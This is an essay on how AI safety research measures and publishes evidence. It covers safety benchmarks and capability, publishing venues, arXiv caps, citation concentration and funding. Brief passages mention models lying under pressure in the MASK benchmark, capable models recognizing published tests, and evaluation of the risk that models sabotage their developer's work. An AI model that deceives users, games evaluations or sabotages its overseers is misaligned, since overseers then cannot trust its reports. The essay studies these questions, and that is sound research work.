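A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can run a method on it and compare the score with earlier ones. A reviewer can see that a method scored higher without understanding why it works.

In "From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture" (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson used interviews and publication data to trace how AI research came to depend on benchmarks. Until the late 1980s, researchers judged progress mainly by peer review and theoretical argument, and they often disagreed. After funders lost patience, the US government steered the field towards tasks of military and commercial interest where progress could be measured. Koch and Peterson argue that this helped the field absorb talent quickly, because newcomers knew exactly what counted as a contribution.

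Researchers also used benchmarks to settle arguments. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Most computer-vision researchers had long regarded neural networks as a dead end, but within a few years most were using them.

The same clarity discouraged work that didn't raise scores. Koch and Peterson think it helped produce a "monoculture" of ever larger deep-learning models, with less work on other approaches and on aims such as explainability. This is hard to prove, because cheap computing power and the companies' money encouraged the same narrowing. Large models also proved extremely useful, so the narrowing may have been worthwhile.

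Researchers who spend years trying to improve their scores on the same test may also end up with methods that work only on that test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by building a new ImageNet test set in the same way as the original. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. The original scores overstated how good the models were but were still a fairly reliable guide to which were best.

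The phage treaty and benchmarks both made strangers' results comparable. The treaty fixed only the materials, so researchers could still ask whatever they liked about them, but a benchmark also fixes the question. If the score doesn't measure what people care about, everyone who tries to raise it is working on the wrong thing. Sparse autoencoder research had this problem for a time, when people improved reconstruction scores without checking whether the features were useful.

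### What safety benchmarks measure

In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for this problem in AI safety. They combined many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's scores correlated with the capability scores.

The correlation with general capability was around 0.8 for some well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests its moral judgments. A correlation of 0.8 means that capability accounts for about 64% of the variation in scores. A company could therefore report progress on "safety" just by training a larger model, as it would have done anyway. But some tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, and on tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable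 models scored as less safe because they knew more.

A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. A model that knows more really may mislead people less, and users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters when someone uses the score to decide where safety research should go, because a problem that capability research solves by itself doesn't need a separate field. One way to separate the two is to write a model's safety score s as

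s = α + β·c + r

where c is its capability score, α and β are constants fitted across many models, and r is the remainder. A safety method that works should raise r. If it raises only c, it is a capability method.

Ren and another group of colleagues answered the criticism with a benchmark, MASK (2025), that separates honesty from knowledge. It first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts a lie only if the model contradicts its own belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so MASK measures something that scale alone hadn't improved. As with any published test, though, a capable model may recognize it.

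### Where AI safety publishes its evidence

AI safety researchers publish their results in forum posts, preprints, company reports and conference papers, often in more than one of these. Each is checked differently, and the field has no single place where researchers check one another's work.

Authors can publish a forum post the day they finish it, and critics can reply publicly within hours. Comments on the 2025 headcount of the field revealed many of its known gaps. Forums also have room for negative results and for arguments that don't fit the format of a paper. But nobody is obliged to check a post, votes partly reflect whether readers like the conclusion, and people outside the community may never see the discussion. Since 2019, LessWrong has tried to make up for some of this with an annual review, in which users criticize posts at least a year old and vote on which have held up. The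 delay helps because some claims have failed by then.

Preprints reach academics who don't read the forums, and they are easier to cite than forum posts. arXiv, machine learning's main preprint server, screens submissions but doesn't referee them. A preprint looks like a finished paper, so a newcomer who doesn't know the authors has little to judge it by except their employer and the number of citations.

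Company reports contain evidence that nobody else can produce, because only the companies can study their unreleased models or their own security failures. The companies also have the clearest conflict of interest, since they decide which results to publish and profit if their models look safe. In 2025, outsiders evaluated companies' models or reports in two exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and had access to material that the public version left out. Both exercises depended on the companies' consent and took so much expert time per report that they can cover only a few of the most important claims.

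Peer review gives a paper readers who don't know the authors and owe them nothing. It also forces authors to explain themselves to people who don't share their assumptions, which helps a community that has often talked mainly to itself. But the process is slow. NeurIPS 2021 took four months from the deadline to the decisions, and a rejected paper has to start again elsewhere. Given the results of the two experiments, a single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence of a borderline paper's quality. Funders and fellowships that treat one conference paper as proof of ability are relying partly on luck.

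A specialist journal could offer better-informed reviewers, but it needs editors, who are even scarcer. Olah helped found *Distill*, an online journal that published some of the best-known early work on interpretability. In 2021 its volunteer editors suspended it, citing burnout and doubts about whether a journal was better than self-publishing. Olah's team at Anthropic has since published most of its work on its own website.

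General machine-learning journals may be a more practical route. NeurIPS (2026) announced that its December conference would include presentations of 88 papers already accepted by journals. Of these, 64 came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. Reviewers should find it easier to agree on these questions than on how important the work is, which the journal doesn't ask them to guess. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a pilot in which senior area chairs mentor area chairs, and *Position* (2026) proposes a system of credits to reward good reviewing. Mentoring directly addresses inexperience, but it takes time from the mentors, who have the least to spare.

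Informal posts and peer review work best when a result goes through both. For example, Google DeepMind's informal post about sparse autoencoders reached people while they were still deciding what to work on, and a fuller comparison appeared at ICML a few months later. Many posts never get such a follow-up, so newcomers have to learn from a mentor which unreviewed claims the field trusts.

### More papers from the same people

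AI tools raise p, the number of papers per person, without adding reviewers. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken about eight years. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that a practical limit used to exist on how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators only had to deal with the few people who far exceeded it. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv's computer-science category for AI had grown more than sixfold in two years, as 闻乐 (2026) reported, and moderators were seeing more "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of work into several.

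On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month in all subjects, and counted rejected papers towards the limit. It called the rule a stopgap while it improves its procedures. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not all its authors, and expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, while monthly growth over the previous two years averaged about 3%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap failed, since there might have been more papers without it. But if most of the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers, a cap of two will do little to stop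 it.

Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv had made the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time its volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. That description of the policy is fair, but the alternative is to admit unscreened papers and leave readers to sort them out, which suits people who already know whom to trust and is hardest on newcomers. In 2025 arXiv also began requiring outside peer review before accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. This relieved its moderators by passing the work to reviewers who were also overloaded.

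Beginners in AI safety should hardly notice the cap, because few of them write more than two papers a month. They may suffer more from the suspicion that papers by unknown authors now face. Polished prose no longer shows that somebody at least took trouble over a paper. ICLR found many submissions in 2026 that cited nonexistent publications. It searched for these citations automatically, had at least three people look at each flagged paper, and rejected every paper with a confirmed case. An invented reference is good evidence of carelessness and quick to verify, but a paper without one may still rest on an unsound experiment.

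AI can also help with reviewing, and may be the only kind of reviewer whose supply can grow as fast as submissions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. In a study at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received feedback from an AI system revised their reviews. Reviewers have also used AI without permission. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers after it flagged about 1% of reviews for breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had agreed to.

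AI reviewers can check the code, citations and calculations in every paper, which no human committee has time to do. But if many conferences use the same few models, they could all miss the mistakes those models tend to overlook, whereas a second human committee would at least consist of different people. Safety research has the further problem that the reviewer may be the kind of system whose reliability is in question.

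Researchers learn to judge evidence partly by reviewing, so a field full of newcomers has the most to lose if its researchers stop reviewing. Gan and Gan modelled an organization that can pay to keep its staff in practice while an automated checker does most of the checking. With the best checker, the organization caught 99.3% of errors but had no incentive to pay for practice, and its staff caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With a poorer checker, staff caught 75% when it first failed. Outside the model, doctors may have lost skill in a similar way. After several clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

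## Whether growth hardens orthodoxy

Overloaded reviewers may reject good papers that don't resemble anything they know, as well as let weak ones through. A field could then gain thousands of researchers while its old ideas remain dominant. Chu and Evans (2021) made the best-known case that this happens, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. They used 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations from the Web of Science, a citation database, with the papers sorted into 241 subjects.

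### How a flood of papers could protect old ones

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. In the first, readers don't have time to read everything, so they classify a new paper by the famous work it resembles, and may skip it if it resembles none. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of well-known papers and avoid ideas they can't present that way. Each new paper then adds to the citations of the papers that already had the most.

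The second mechanism is competition among new ideas. A new idea needs time to pass from reader to reader, and in a crowded field other new ideas keep interrupting its spread. Chu and Evans compare this to grains falling on a sandpile. If the grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall fast, many small avalanches interfere with one another and none gets far. More experienced reviewers might weaken the first mechanism but would do little about the second.

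The figures below are predictions from Chu and Evans's fitted trends for fields of different sizes. The first row gives the correlation between the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers mostly cite it without citing the work it built on.

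| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the top 50 | 0.25 | | 0.74 |
| Papers scored as disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers above a high threshold of disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | | Under 1 year |

Citations also became more unequal. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations and the bottom half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half little more than 20%. In the largest fields, the top papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

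The last row of the table fits the sandpile comparison. In small fields, successful papers rose slowly, as we would expect if readers found them through other papers' references. In large fields, most new papers never reached the top, and those that did got there almost at once.

### Size, age and chance

Fields usually age as they grow, and an older field may have a stable canon because it has found work worth building on. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they control for the calendar year and for fixed differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Two such increases, from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year, would add 0.18, whereas the table shows a difference of 0.49.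 The 0.18 is uncertain because size and age are hard to separate, but the headline figures probably overstate the effect of growth alone.

Chance may also account for some of the difference. Suppose a leading paper averages 10 citations a year in a small field and 1,000 in a large one. Random variation would typically move the first figure by about 3, or 30%, and the second by about 30, or 3%. The small field's ranking would therefore shuffle more each year even if researchers' opinions of the papers stayed the same. Chance could also help explain why top papers keep their citations better in large fields, because papers in small fields are more likely to rank high after one lucky year, and such papers tend to fall back in the next.

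According to the supplement, in electrical engineering, the largest field, each of a researcher's citations was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the most-cited 0.1% of papers when the field was ten times bigger. The field's size when the researcher entered it mattered far less. So crowding led veterans as well as newcomers to cite the most-cited papers more often.

A field can also have a stable list of most-cited papers without having an orthodoxy. In molecular biology, the most-cited paper every year since 1982 has been a 1976 description of a way to measure protein with a dye, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly stagnated. *Physics Today*'s *It's all too much* (2021) considered whether such methods papers might explain the whole pattern and concluded that they didn't, at least in physics. The most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not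 about methods, and one of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But people also cite papers out of habit or to attack them, and citation counts don't show whether researchers who depart from the accepted view harm their careers by doing so, as they would in an orthodoxy.

### The trouble with measuring disruption

The disruption index of a paper is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

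A paper's disruption index, D, is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5, D is 5/20, or 0.25. D runs from −1, when all these later papers cite the paper alongside its references, to 1, when they all cite it instead of its references. Chu and Evans call a paper disruptive if D is above zero, meaning that F is larger than B.

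A paper with no references can't have any B or R, so it scores 1 once somebody cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that such papers had distorted a 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which reported a long decline in the disruptiveness of papers and patents. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 from a chart, although they were still in the analysis. Without them, the decline for papers almost vanished. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 had some. Such errors are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

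Longer reference lists cause a different bias. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that the average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. This increases R and pushes the index towards zero. Longer lists can also bias Chu and Evans's 49% and 13%, which depend only on whether D is positive. R doesn't affect that, but more references give later papers more chances to cite one of them, which increases B. Suppose each paper that cites a given paper has a 5% chance, independently, of citing any one of its references. With 7 references, 70% of the citing papers would cite none, and the paper would count as disruptive. With 51 references, only 7% would cite none, and an equally original paper would not count as disruptive. Petersen and colleagues add that a change in how often researchers cite themselves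 can also distort the sign of the index. In their analysis, which allowed for such changes, disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), defended its finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They applied the critics' statistical correction and still found a decline between 1945 and 2010, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also showed that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' main database weren't research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which don't cite anything. *Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had softened their title, which VUB, their university in Brussels, gives as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption".

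Some decline probably remains after these corrections, but it is much smaller than the first reports suggested. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies. Most found a decline, including some that used text or other evidence instead of citations. Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, so it is not neutral. One study on the list found that the disruptiveness of AI research fell until 2014 and then rose, just as deep learning was drawing people into the field, which is awkward for the view that growth causes the decline. Other studies on the list found a continuing decline in AI.

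These critics studied change over time rather than field size, and they didn't rerun Chu and Evans's analysis. The same biases could still affect it, because fields mostly published the most papers in recent years, when reference lists were longer. The fall from 49% to 13% is therefore poor evidence that large fields have fewer original ideas. The finding that large fields have more concentrated citations and more stable top papers doesn't depend on the disruption index. It still holds as a correlation, but after accounting for age and chance, the correlation is weaker than it appears in the table.

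### Fast growth in a small field

AI safety is still small but has grown very quickly, so its growth rate may matter more than its size. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) studied both the growth rate and its effects in 16 disciplines between 1980 and 2019, without using the disruption index. The lists of the 50 most-cited papers became more stable, and the papers that together received 80% of each year's citations became almost five years older on average.

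To isolate the effect of growth, Houssard and colleagues simulated a literature in which references follow a fixed rule. Each reference has an 80% chance of going to a paper that has already been cited, with more-cited papers more likely to be chosen. Otherwise it goes to a recent uncited paper. Papers that stay uncited for more than two years drop out. Among simulated literatures of the same size, those that had grown faster had more unequal citations and a more stable list of the 50 most-cited papers. When so many new papers appear at once, each gets too few early citations to catch up with the established ones.

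The fastest growth in these simulations was about 65% a year. The number of AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, so the model would predict a strong advantage for papers that were famous before then. However, the model assumes that all papers are equally good, and Houssard and colleagues don't estimate how much of the real trend is due to growth. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023) notes that researchers still disagree about whether citations have become more concentrated over time.

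In AI, by contrast, rapid growth doesn't seem to have tied researchers to old papers. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) compared 15 fields using papers posted on arXiv from 2013 to 2022. In the AI fields, cited works became more recent, while more established fields showed no such trend. Submissions to the main computational linguistics conferences rose fivefold in the same period. The age of citations doesn't show whether researchers became more alike, however, because they could all be citing the same few recent papers.

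### When evaluators prefer their own side

An orthodoxy can last without any crowding. Akerlof and Michaillat, in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, modelled a science with two paradigms, one more accurate than the other. Tenured scientists decide which candidates get tenure, and they favour those who share their paradigm. The model's "power" is the chance that unbiased evaluators would turn down a candidate who holds the false paradigm. Power is low when scientists can't use the evidence to distinguish good theories from bad ones. The false paradigm may then win, and only an increase in power can start a recovery. Michaillat, in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, explains that when evidence is weak, a slight bias is enough to stop the better theory altogether, rather than merely delay it.

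A simplified version shows how. Let x be the share of evaluators who hold the true paradigm, and π the power. Each candidate meets one evaluator at random, and evaluators reject a fraction h of the otherwise acceptable candidates from the other side. The chances of success are then

true paradigm: 1 − h(1 − x)

false paradigm: (1 − π)(1 − hx)

If candidates learn their paradigm from the existing members, so that a share x of them hold the true one, the true paradigm gains ground only when

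x > (h − π) / (h(2 − π))

With h = 0.3 and π = 0.1, the threshold is 35%, so a true paradigm that starts with 20% of the field will die out even though the evidence favors it. If power is 0.3 or higher, a true paradigm prevails whatever share of the field it starts with.

Growth alone doesn't change the threshold. If the incumbents train all the newcomers, faster intake only speeds up the field's movement in the direction it was already going. Newcomers from elsewhere can change the outcome. Suppose 60% of applicants hold the true paradigm and 80% of evaluators oppose it. About 57% of those hired will still hold the true paradigm, and by the time the field has doubled, 39% of its members will hold it, which is above the threshold. But growth can reduce power, because hurried evaluators check less. If power falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to 43%, and the same influx isn't enough.

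Who reviews papers also matters. Several large conferences now give more reviewing to people who submit more papers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific. These five came to dominate reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and present the result only as proof that this could happen.

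In AI safety, the power of the available tests varies greatly between questions. Once researchers had the data, they could compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes using an afternoon of computing, and many changed their minds when the autoencoders performed worse. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether today's methods will fail on much more capable systems. Akerlof and Michaillat's model therefore suggests that AI safety researchers should quickly drop methods that don't work, but that their beliefs about future systems could depend for a long time on who hires whom.

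### When a star leaves

In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other people published about 8% more. Many of these other people were new to the subfield. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

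Few of the stars controlled journals or grant committees when they died, so outsiders seem to have stayed away without anyone blocking them. They may have thought it pointless to challenge a star in the star's own subfield. Fewer outsiders entered after a star's death when the subfield was close-knit or the star's former collaborators held influential positions.

Growth could weaken a star's influence over a field, because most newcomers have never met the star and don't depend on the star's good opinion. It could also strengthen that influence, because a founder who trains the first large cohort soon has former students on many committees, as the founders of the phage group must have had. The result probably depends on who trains the newcomers, as in the tenure example. Azoulay and colleagues studied the deaths of stars in established areas of biology, not an influx of researchers, so their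 data can't show which effect is larger.

One event in AI safety is faintly similar. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admitted that its recent research had largely failed. By analogy with the biologists, outsiders might have moved into agent foundations with new approaches, but by one account the admission put people off instead. An institute that gives up makes room for newcomers, as a scientist's death does, but it also suggests that the subject is unpromising.

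### Where AI safety falls on the scale

AI safety produces about 1,000 papers a year at the main machine-learning conferences, which puts it at the small end of the range of field sizes Chu and Evans studied. In fields of that size, the list of the 50 most-cited papers kept changing, and about half of all papers counted as disruptive. Taken at face value, this means AI safety is still too small for crowding to have fixed its canon.

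The comparison is only a rough guide. Chu and Evans studied large groups of journals, whereas AI safety is a topic that a language model picked out of three conferences. The count omits the blog posts and company reports that contain many of the field's best-known ideas. Chu and Evans's data also end in 2014, before most of today's machine-learning literature existed. Most importantly, AI safety is for many purposes a small part of a much larger field, because safety researchers cite machine-learning papers and answer to machine-learning reviewers.

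Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025. AI now accounts for more than half of the field's papers. They measured how unevenly attention was spread over keywords, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The score barely moved for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Over the whole period, 54% of researchers' moves between subfields of computer science were into AI.

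Computer science had been growing long before 2017, so size alone doesn't explain why attention narrowed then. The success of one design explains it better, and following a success is often sensible. Some of the narrowing is also automatic, since AI papers share a vocabulary and there are now more of them. Evans is an author of both this study and the earlier one, so this study is less independent support for the theory than it may seem.

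Someone could calculate Chu and Evans's first measure for AI safety by ranking the most-cited safety papers each year and checking how much the order changes. Because the numbers are small, they would have to compare the result with the changes expected from chance alone.

### One large funder

A field of any size can develop an orthodoxy if one organization pays for most of it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers on safety. The next most often acknowledged philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8.

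Suppose any given funder has a 20% chance of backing an unusual proposal. If there is only one funder, 80% of such proposals get nothing. If ten funders decide independently, 89% get money from at least one. The advantage disappears if all ten ask the same few experts for advice, which is quite likely in a small field. A single funder can also spread its money deliberately, and Open Philanthropy supported both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theorists and university groups that ran experiments.

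The 120 papers are about 5% of all the safety papers and a fifth of those with a detectable link to the field's organizations and funders. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers and OpenAI staff on 74, and company employees don't need grants. The search used a fixed list of funders, so it would miss any science agency that wasn't on it. But acknowledgements understate Open Philanthropy's influence, because it has funded training programmes such as MATS, whose fellows may thank only the programme.

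So a single philanthropy has had great influence over the dedicated organizations but much less over the conference papers. Newer public money may reduce its influence further, particularly if agencies such as ARIA choose advisers from outside the field.

### An old orthodoxy or a new one

Some of the field's critics think the founding network was already an orthodoxy, and they are partly right. The people who ran the main forum, gave career advice and awarded the prizes largely shared the view that very capable AI could arrive soon and end in catastrophe. Someone who doubted this would presumably have struggled to find a job at an organization dedicated to the field. But the founders disagreed about almost everything else, including whether to prove theorems or run experiments, and whether to work for AI companies.

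The influx has weakened the founders' control over what gets published, because researchers with no detectable link to the field's organizations and funders now write most of its conference papers. The outsiders Azoulay studied often waited until a star scientist had died before entering a field, whereas these researchers arrived while most of the founders were still active. They could probably do so because universities and conferences offered salaries and publications that the founders didn't control. The field's dedicated organizations, however, still choose their own staff and fellows, and can keep choosing people who agree with them.

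Researchers who publish at conferences have to satisfy machine-learning reviewers instead. These reviewers usually expect experiments on existing models and comparisons with other methods, and benchmarks have strengthened that preference. A careful argument about systems that don't exist yet may do well on LessWrong and have almost no chance at NeurIPS. Growth has added many jobs and chances to publish, but few for people who want to do that kind of theory. The four largest topics make up 73% of the conference papers, but this doesn't by itself show that anyone is enforcing a view, since those may be the best topics.

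Researchers could test for orthodoxy by writing pairs of equally good grant proposals, one assuming that current safety methods will keep working as models improve and the other that they will fail. Panels from safety organizations and from machine-learning departments would each score one proposal from every pair, without knowing that the other proposal exists. If the field's founding beliefs are an orthodoxy, the safety panels should score the optimistic proposals lower. If researchers from machine learning have brought in an orthodoxy of their own, the machine-learning panels should score the pessimistic proposals lower, especially those without experiments.

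Until someone does this, the best evidence is what has happened to people who dissented. The Google DeepMind researchers who reported that sparse autoencoders did badly don't seem to have suffered for it. Nanda still leads the team, and Conmy moved to Anthropic, the company that had done most to make the method popular. But these researchers were already well known. A beginner with the same results might have had trouble getting anyone to read them, and one who dropped the project for fear of annoying a mentor would have left no record.

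## How a growing field splits and redraws its boundaries

Researchers whose work is ignored in one part of a field sometimes start a new subfield with its own meetings and reviewers. But a field that keeps growing would probably split even if every reviewer were fair, because nobody can read everything their colleagues publish.

Suppose a field publishes P pages a year, and two of its members each read R of them, chosen at random. On average, they have R²/P pages in common. If each reads 1,000 pages, they share 200 when the field publishes 5,000 pages a year and only 33 when it publishes 30,000. If the 30,000 pages are divided equally among four subfields and everyone reads only their own, two people in the same subfield share 133 pages, and two people in different subfields share none.

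Specialists can therefore still discuss their work in detail with some colleagues, but they lose touch with the rest. In time each subfield acquires its own journals, vocabulary and reviewers. The formula exaggerates the effect, because real readers don't choose what to read at random and even distant colleagues share a canon.

### The *Physical Review*

The *Physical Review* published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. The postwar boom in physics PhDs filled its pages, and Kaiser describes how its editors tried to cope. In 1951 the editor, Samuel Goudsmit, worked part-time with two secretaries and an assistant. By the early 1970s the staff numbered 30. Goudsmit advised a reader short of shelf space to tear out the articles he wanted and discard the rest, and a physicist at Caltech reduced two feet of journals to a few inches this way. In 1962 Goudsmit reported that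 issues were close to 500 pages, the most the printer could bind. They had long passed the size at which a subscriber "looks only at the few articles in his own narrow field".

Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Berkeley, proposed separate journals for experimentalists and theorists in 1949. Before a meeting of the American Physical Society in January 1955, Goudsmit sent members a ballot on a different split, with solid-state physics in one journal and nuclear and high-energy physics in the other. Hundreds replied, most of them in favour. Goudsmit noted that most supporters were solid-state physicists, who felt that nuclear physics was crowding them out. The society's council refused. Its publications committee recorded the reasons as "ideological", because influential council members deplored any move to divide physics into compartments.

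The council's principle lasted less than ten years. From 1963 the journal came out in two sections, with continuous page numbers and a single index so that libraries could still bind them together. Two years later members could subscribe to just one section, and only 45% kept both. Their choices are probably better evidence of how physicists read than the ballot, in which people with a grievance had the most reason to vote. Some subscribers, though, may just have wanted less paper. The editors divided the journal further in 1966 and 1967, and in 1970 they split it into four separate journals.

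By then the growth that had forced the split was over. Submissions rose by 420 in 1968, but they fell by 115 in 1970 and stayed level for the rest of the decade. The journals remained separate anyway. A split can outlast the growth that caused it because editors and readers get used to it.

*Physics Abstracts*, which summarized articles from physics journals around the world, had to keep subdividing its subject index. In 1930 the index had eight main categories, and only electricity and magnetism was divided further, into four subcategories. Nuclear physics had six subcategories by 1955 and 35 by 1965, when solid-state physics had 38. By 1967 the American Institute of Physics could no longer fit all the headings for its own indexes into one list, so it tried printing a separate list for each specialty.

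The institute also worried about whether beginners could find articles. In 1960 it gave 36 graduate students the first pages of 15 articles, with titles and authors blacked out, and timed how long they took to find them in one of five indexes. The group averages ranged from 1.4 to 6.2 minutes per article. The subscription figures are more direct evidence than the longer indexes that physicists had stopped talking to one another. The indexes could have grown just because indexers divide any heading that covers too many papers.

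### Arguing over who belongs

Each side in the *Physical Review* dispute accepted that the other was doing physics. In other disputes, people disagree about who belongs to the field at all. Gieryn (1983) introduced the term "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* for scientists' efforts to describe science in ways that set it apart from non-science.

One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when his rival was the Church, but as abstract and theoretical when his rivals were engineers, whom many Britons credited with steam engines and telegraphs. He chose the description that helped his case, but Gieryn didn't consider this dishonest, because science is all of these things.

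According to Gieryn, people are likely to do boundary-work when they want to expand into territory that others claim, keep rivals away from money and authority, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders. He expected specialties within science to do the same. Rapid growth should create more occasions for boundary-work, because more people want to use the field's name and more money depends on who can.

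A young field also has to win people over. Frickel and Gross (2005) tried to explain when groups with unorthodox ideas succeed in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. Muehlhauser (2014) summarizes their four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with their field's main trends. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as jobs and funding, places where members can get to know potential recruits, and members who present their ideas in ways that fit recruits' existing concerns. Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point, and nobody had tested them systematically.

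A young field may face a trade-off between recruiting widely and keeping a sharp identity. People who fear human extinction from AI can attract more machine-learning researchers by talking about reliable models, which those researchers already care about. But the more they do this, the harder it is to tell from the field's name what its members believe or work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took roughly this approach in 2016, and robustness researchers could then belong to AI safety without changing their work.

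### AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can challenge, mostly from systems already in use. It grew out of social science, applied ethics and studies of products such as face-recognition software, rather than splitting from AI safety. Philosophers and others who wrote about superintelligence inspired much of AI safety. As both fields grew, they began to compete for attention.

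In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled a paper "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if all its keywords came from one field's list, and "mixed" otherwise. Only 9.5% were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one community, more than expected by chance.

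The divide is probably real, but this figure overstates it. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors of a safety paper all receive its keywords, which automatically makes them look alike, and the statistical tests don't correct for this. About half of the authors had also used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller excluded anyone with fewer than two papers, which removed 78% of all authors, presumably including most newcomers, so the study can't show whether newcomers are closing the gap.

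Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Co-author networks often depend on a few people, as they did when other young fields joined up, so most of this dependence has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, moderately lower than the 21.5% under random labels.

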